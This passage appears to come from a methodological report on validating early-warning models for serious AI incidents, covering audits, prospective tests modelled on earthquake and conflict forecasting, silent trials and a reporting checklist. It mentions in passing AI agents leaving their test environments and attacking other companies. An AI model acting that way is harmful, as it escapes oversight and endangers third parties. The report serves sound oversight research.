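A developer can object that its logs contain trade secrets and customers' private conversations. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential. They propose letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement and giving the public a redacted report. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Validation also requires little information to leave the premises. For the 94 quarters checked in the worked example, the validator needs to know only whether and when an incident happened, although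 the blinded assessors would need to read the details on site.

Security is a stronger objection, because the record of a breach may describe a weakness that the victim has not yet fixed, and each additional person with access could leak it. Having auditors work on site reduces this risk but does not remove it. Auditors could also wait until the victim has fixed the weakness, since a validation can usually be delayed by a few months.

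Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer. An auditor's findings, like a company's own candid report, could become evidence against the company, and a non-disclosure agreement does not normally prevent a court from demanding documents. Chen and colleagues suggest liability protection, or credit with regulators, for companies that disclose near misses. Extending such protection to serious incidents could leave victims without compensation. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith auditing that avoids this kind of gap. This would make auditors' work safer but would not shield developers from the consequences of an incident.

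Some developers may still refuse to be audited. If audits are voluntary, the companies that agree are likely to be those with the least to hide or the best records, so a correction based on them cannot be extended to the others. If 5 of the 20 hypothetical developers declined, the validator should calculate the corrected sensitivity for the 15 that took part and, for the other five, report only the wide bounds that apply when the number of hidden incidents is unknown.

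## Testing the model forward in time when its warnings lead to action

An audit makes the record of past quarters more trustworthy, but the people who designed the model may still remember what happened in those quarters. A prospective test avoids this problem because the validator scores the model only on incidents that happen after it has given its warnings. Researchers have tested earthquake and conflict forecasts this way for years. Early-warning models for AI incidents are harder to test because someone may act on a warning and prevent the incident that would have shown it to be right.

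### The steps of a prospective test

For the invented model and its 20 developers, a test could work as follows:

1. Before the first quarter, the validator deposits the model, the threshold and the definition of an incident with a public archive, along with rules for missing inputs and for developers that merge or close.
2. On the first day of each quarter, someone outside the design team runs the model on the data available that morning and saves all 20 scores, including those below the threshold.
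3. The same day, the validator publishes a digital fingerprint of the score file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and keeps the file itself sealed.
4. The developers' reporting staff and the assessors who classify events do not see the scores.
5. The validator scores each quarter on two dates fixed in advance, for example 6 and 18 months after it ends.
6. After each scoring date, the validator publishes every alarm and every miss, and lists any quarter in which the model failed to run.

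With 20 developers and four possible scores each, there are only about a trillion possible files, so a fast computer could discover the scores by trying every file until one matched the fingerprint. Adding a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint prevents this.

The second scoring date allows for late disclosures. One of the events that OpenAI reported in September 2026 happened in October 2025, so its disclosure would have come too late for the six-month scoring date but in time for the later one.

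### What earthquake and conflict forecasters fix in advance

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) is an international network of centres that has tested earthquake forecasts since 2007. The Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS) forecasts deaths in armed conflict and invites other researchers to compete on the same task. The table compares their rules with those of the invented test. The CSEP rules are described in Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018), *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, and the VIEWS rules in Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*.

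| | CSEP | VIEWS challenge | Invented AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Map cell and magnitude range, over a set period | Country or grid cell, by month | Developer-quarter |
| Source of outcomes | Earthquake catalogue agreed beforehand | Death counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program | Audited incident reports |
| Who runs the model | The testing centre, if forecasts change over time | The competing teams | Someone outside the design team |
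| Deadline | Start of the test period | June 23, 2024, for July 2024 to June 2025 | First day of each quarter |

In both fields, the modellers have no say in the outcomes used to test their models. CSEP's testers use the agreed catalogue without reinterpreting it afterwards. In an earlier VIEWS competition, a scoring committee independent of both the organisers and the participants judged the entries (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022, *United they stand*). AI incidents have no comparable catalogue.

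The VIEWS challenge also asked for forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, because a single future year provides little data. The teams submitted their final versions in June 2024, when those outcomes were already public, so only the forecasts from July 2024 onwards were prospective.

Comparisons between models can easily blur the difference between live forecasts and backtests. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a new model, ShapeFinder, with VIEWS over four half-years in 2022 and 2023. VIEWS had issued its forecasts live, up to 36 months ahead. ShapeFinder's forecasts came from a backtest using data cut off just before each half-year, so a better score for ShapeFinder would be weaker evidence than if both models had forecast live.

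### What the forward tests found

CSEP's longest-running experiment uses forecasts for California that modellers submitted before January 1, 2006. Schorlemmer and colleagues report that the locations of many small past earthquakes predicted later moderate and strong ones better than many models based on faults or ground movement. But small and large earthquakes come from much the same physical process, which may not be true of minor and serious AI incidents.

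The best of these forecasts, HKJ, became the benchmark. Other researchers then combined it with rival models and fitted the combinations to the 31 California earthquakes of 2006–2010. Five combinations beat HKJ significantly on the same earthquakes, even after a penalty for the extra fitting. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, tested 16 combinations on the 40 earthquakes of the next ten years, and none was significantly better than HKJ. They attribute this to a fit that was unstable over time. Forty earthquakes are too few to rule out a small advantage, especially since several came in clusters, but the large gains on the original data did not carry over to the later earthquakes.

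Forward tests can be much more informative when there are more events. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* covers 27 models, more than 50,000 next-day forecasts and 597 earthquakes. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with the locations and 95% with the magnitudes. The supplement by Bayona, Serafini and colleagues covers stronger earthquakes in two scoring periods, with only seven and six events, and the models' scores swung sharply at the start of each. System failures permanently destroyed some forecasts, so an AI validator should store copies of the score files in more than one place.

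A ten-year test can be long enough to rank models. In *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues found that the rankings stayed stable over time, although no model adequately described how earthquakes cluster. But Schorlemmer and colleagues note that tests of earthquake hazard at a single site have very little statistical power. Tests on a single AI developer have the same problem, because at the invented base rate a developer would have a serious incident about once in 12 years.

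In conflict forecasting, simple benchmarks have been hard to beat. Hegre and colleagues report that most models in the earlier competition scored worse on common measures than a model that always predicted no change in the number of deaths. In February 2025, partway through the 2023/24 challenge, the organisers' benchmark led both the country and grid-cell rankings, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that helps run VIEWS.

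The results depend on the task and the measure. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), a new model and an older VIEWS model both clearly beat a no-change rule at forecasting three types of violence. The Brier score was a partial exception, because the no-change rule's cautious forecasts did well on it. For AI incidents, the closest equivalent to the no-change rule is the recent-incident rule described earlier.

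### When a warning prevents the incident

Forecasting an earthquake cannot stop it. Conflict forecasts could help prevent violence, but Hegre and colleagues consider it more realistic to expect help in limiting its consequences. An AI inspector has more control over the outcome. If an alarm leads to a visit and the inspector finds a test environment with an open internet connection, closing the connection may prevent a breach.

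Suppose that visits after the invented model's alarms prevent four of the six incidents it predicted:

| Invented data | Nobody acts on alarms | Visits prevent four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 6 | 2 |
| False alarms | 34 | 38 |
| Misses | 2 | 2 |
| Precision | 2.5 × 6 = 15% | 2.5 × 2 = 5% |
| Sensitivity | 6/8 = 75% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Net benefit at a 4% threshold | 0.0115 | 0.0010 |

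Measured net benefit falls by about 90%, even though the alarms led to four fewer breaches. A worse model whose alarms prevented nothing could produce the same counts. If visits prevented half of the predicted incidents instead of two-thirds, the two remaining correct alarms would imply that there were originally four, for a true sensitivity of 4/6, or 67%. The validator therefore cannot calculate the model's true performance without knowing how often visits prevent incidents.

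*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, describes a related dilemma in which validating a risk model requires observing the outcomes that the model is meant to help people avoid.

Medical researchers have the same problem. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, point out that a model appears to deteriorate faster the more effectively doctors act on it, because successful treatment weakens the link between the patient's risk factors and the outcome. Refitting the model to the new records may then make it worse, so they recommend including the treatments in the model.

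Retraining could make the invented AI model's predictions alternate between high and low. Incidents occur in 15% of its alarm quarters without visits and 5% with them. Suppose the regulator visits when the predicted risk is at least 10%. A model retrained after a period of visits would predict 5% for these quarters, so the visits would stop and the risk would return to 15%. The next retraining would raise the prediction to 15%, and the visits would restart.

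Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this kind of feedback a general theory in *Performative Prediction*. They define a model's performative risk as its average error on the data that arise when people use that model:

performative risk(θ) = average of loss(z, θ) over data z from D(θ)

θ stands for the model's settings, loss measures its error on a case z, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from using the model. Ordinary validation assumes that this distribution would be the same whichever model people used.

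They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use would leave it unchanged. Under certain conditions on the loss, repeated retraining leads to a stable model if

ε < γ/β

ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly its slope can change. A regulator who visits every developer above a threshold and none below it can violate this condition, because a tiny change in a score can start or stop a visit. A stable model is also not necessarily the best one, since its predictions only have to match the conditions that its own use creates.

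For an inspector, the useful prediction is the risk a developer would face without a visit, which is 15% throughout the example. Estimating this risk requires some cases in which nobody responded, or another way to judge whether an alarm was justified.

### Measuring performance when people may act

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data but nobody who could respond sees its alarms. *The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes one for a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 in development but only 0.50 in the first trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

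A silent trial of an AI early-warning model could reveal broken inputs or an unexpected number of alarms within a few quarters, but it would provide much less information about sensitivity. At the invented rate, about three incidents would occur in two years, and even if the model caught all three, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be 29% to 100%. If visits prevent half of the incidents they precede, keeping the alarms secret for those two years would also allow about one preventable breach.

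Once people can see the alarms, the validator should record who learned of each one, what they did and when, and what they found. The log shows which alarms got no response, but those alarms are not a representative sample. Inspectors are likely to act on the alarms they find most convincing, so the ones they ignore will probably have a lower risk.

Choosing at random which alarms get a response solves this problem. The invented model gives 30 alarms in five years at its lower alarm score, 0.10. The regulator could respond to a random half of these borderline alarms while responding to every alarm at 0.30. If it eventually wants to respond to all alarms, it can add a randomly chosen group of developers each quarter and compare them with those still waiting.

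Randomisation makes the comparison fair but does not provide more incidents. Suppose visits reduce the risk after a borderline alarm from 10% to 5%. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 430 borderline alarms in each group. At six alarms a year in total, collecting them would take more than 140 years.

Scoring the model on what inspectors find is much faster. Suppose they confirm a serious fault, such as a test environment connected to real systems, on 40% of visits after an alarm and on 10% of visits to randomly chosen developers with no alarm. About 29 visits of each kind would give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. At eight visits of each kind per year, this would take less than four years, although the random visits would double the inspectors' workload.

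As in an audit, the inspectors must follow the same procedure on both kinds of visit and not know which kind they are making. The protocol must also define what counts as a confirmed fault, since almost any company has some weakness. Jackson and colleagues recommend a similar approach, partial validation, in which researchers test individual parts of a risk model when they cannot test the whole. Confirmed faults show that alarms lead inspectors to real problems, but not that those problems would have caused serious incidents. The validator should therefore report confirmed faults separately, like near misses.

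### When silence is unacceptable

A silent trial is justified only if there is real doubt about whether acting on the alarms does more good than harm. With the invented values used earlier, responding to an alarm at a predicted probability of 0.10 is worth 1.5 units on average, compared with 6.5 units at 0.30. These figures assume that the model's probabilities are right, which the trial is meant to check. Even so, they are a reason to silence only borderline alarms, because withholding stronger ones would lose more of the benefit of responding.

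Anyone who sees concrete evidence of an incident, such as a log showing an agent leaving its test environment, should tell the people who can stop the agent, whatever score the model gave. Waiting is also unacceptable when a warning points to possible deaths or irreversible damage and a simple check could reduce the danger. A developer running its own silent trial must still meet its legal deadlines for reporting incidents.

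The standard is stricter than in many medical trials because some of those at risk have not consented. A company that an AI agent might attack usually does not know the trial exists, so it cannot agree to take part as a patient can.

Before the silent trial begins, the validator should appoint an independent monitor who sees every alarm and can disclose it. The protocol should state the grounds for disclosure and name the person to contact at each developer. If the monitor disclosed every alarm at 0.30 in the invented dataset, three of the eight incidents would no longer be part of the silent trial. The validator should count those cases separately, because dropping the strongest warnings would make the model look worse.

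### When a past validation no longer holds

AI developers change their systems much faster than serious incidents accumulate. By the end of a five-year test, few of the AI models that produced the first incidents will still be in use. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues did not agree on how often to update risk models, but they generally thought that changes in the evidence, and not only the calendar, should prompt updates. Possible triggers include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a central assumption. A list of the assumptions, with the evidence for each, makes such a failure easier to recognise.

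Changes in the law can change the outcome that a model is meant to predict. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, before lawmakers adopted California's definition. A validator who used the earlier version would be testing the model against an outcome that the law no longer uses. A five-year test starting in January 2027 would also span both of the EU's planned start dates for high-risk duties, and either date could cause a surge in reports.

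Developers may also learn which indicators the regulator watches. If unresolved safety alerts raise a company's risk score, staff can close alerts without fixing the faults. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a similar response, in which loan applicants changed their details to get better credit scores. Keeping the indicators secret makes them harder to manipulate, but it also stops outsiders from checking the model and developers from challenging a wrong score. A regulator could instead publish the indicators and use random visits to check whether they still point to real faults.

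| Change | Results that no longer hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model, an input or the threshold | All earlier performance figures | Start a new count of incidents |
| The definition or reporting duty | Comparisons across the date of the change | Relabel old incidents or report the periods separately |
| A new generation or use of AI systems | Sensitivity and calibration for those systems | Treat old figures as provisional and start a new forward test |
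| The response to alarms | Precision, sensitivity and calibration | Separate results from before and after the change |
| Developers adapt to an indicator | The link between that indicator and incidents | Compare it with faults found on random visits |

Other changes may show up first in the number of alarms. The invented model raises an average of eight a year. If alarms were independent, fewer than 3 or more than 14 in a year would be unusual, so either result should lead to a review. Repeated alarms for the same developer would make the normal range wider.

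An unexpected incident can also be a reason for review. The invented model gives its lowest score, 0.002, to about 40 developer-quarters a year. If that score is correct, at least one incident should occur in this group in about one year in 13, and two or more in about one year in 330. A single incident justifies an investigation, and two in the same year would be strong evidence that the lowest scores are wrong.

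A regulator can keep using a model after its validation has expired if the alternative is choosing developers at random or relying on an untested rule. The regulator should then say that the old performance figures no longer apply and avoid basing severe measures on an alarm alone.

### A checklist for judging someone else's validation

Medical researchers have a standard list of what to report about a prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues published the current version, *TRIPOD+AI*, in 2024, with 27 items that cover both traditional statistics and machine learning. One item is about any treatments patients received, which correspond here to the actions taken after an alarm. The checklist below adapts several items to AI incidents. It also lists signs of trouble, because a fully reported study can still be unsound.

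| Question for the validator | Reason for concern |
|---|---|
| What did the model predict, for which developers and how far ahead? | The definition or the list of developers changed after incidents became known |
| When did you fix the model and threshold? | No dated copy exists, or the report gives only the best threshold |
| When did each input become available? | Some inputs reflect an incident or an existing suspicion |
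| How many incidents were there, and at how many developers? | The report gives percentages without counts |
| How uncertain are the results? | Confidence intervals are missing or ignore linked incidents |
| What are the base rate and the number of false alarms per year? | The report stresses accuracy or uses an artificially balanced test set |
| Did the model beat simple rules? | Nobody tested a rule based on recent incidents |
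| Who reported the outcomes, and who checked quarters without a report? | The developers' own reports are the only source |
| Did the people who classified incidents know about the alarms? | The model's owner decided borderline cases |
| What did you do about missing data? | Developers that refused access disappeared from the results |
| What did people do after each alarm? | The report counts every prevented incident as a false alarm, or every false alarm as a success |
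| Can outsiders see every alarm, miss and failed run? | The report describes selected successes |
| Who paid for and carried out the test? | The same organisation sells the model and audits it |
| What has changed since the test? | The AI systems, reporting duties or responses are new |
| Does the threshold suit the person who will use the alarms? | Their costs or number of inspectors differ from those in the test |
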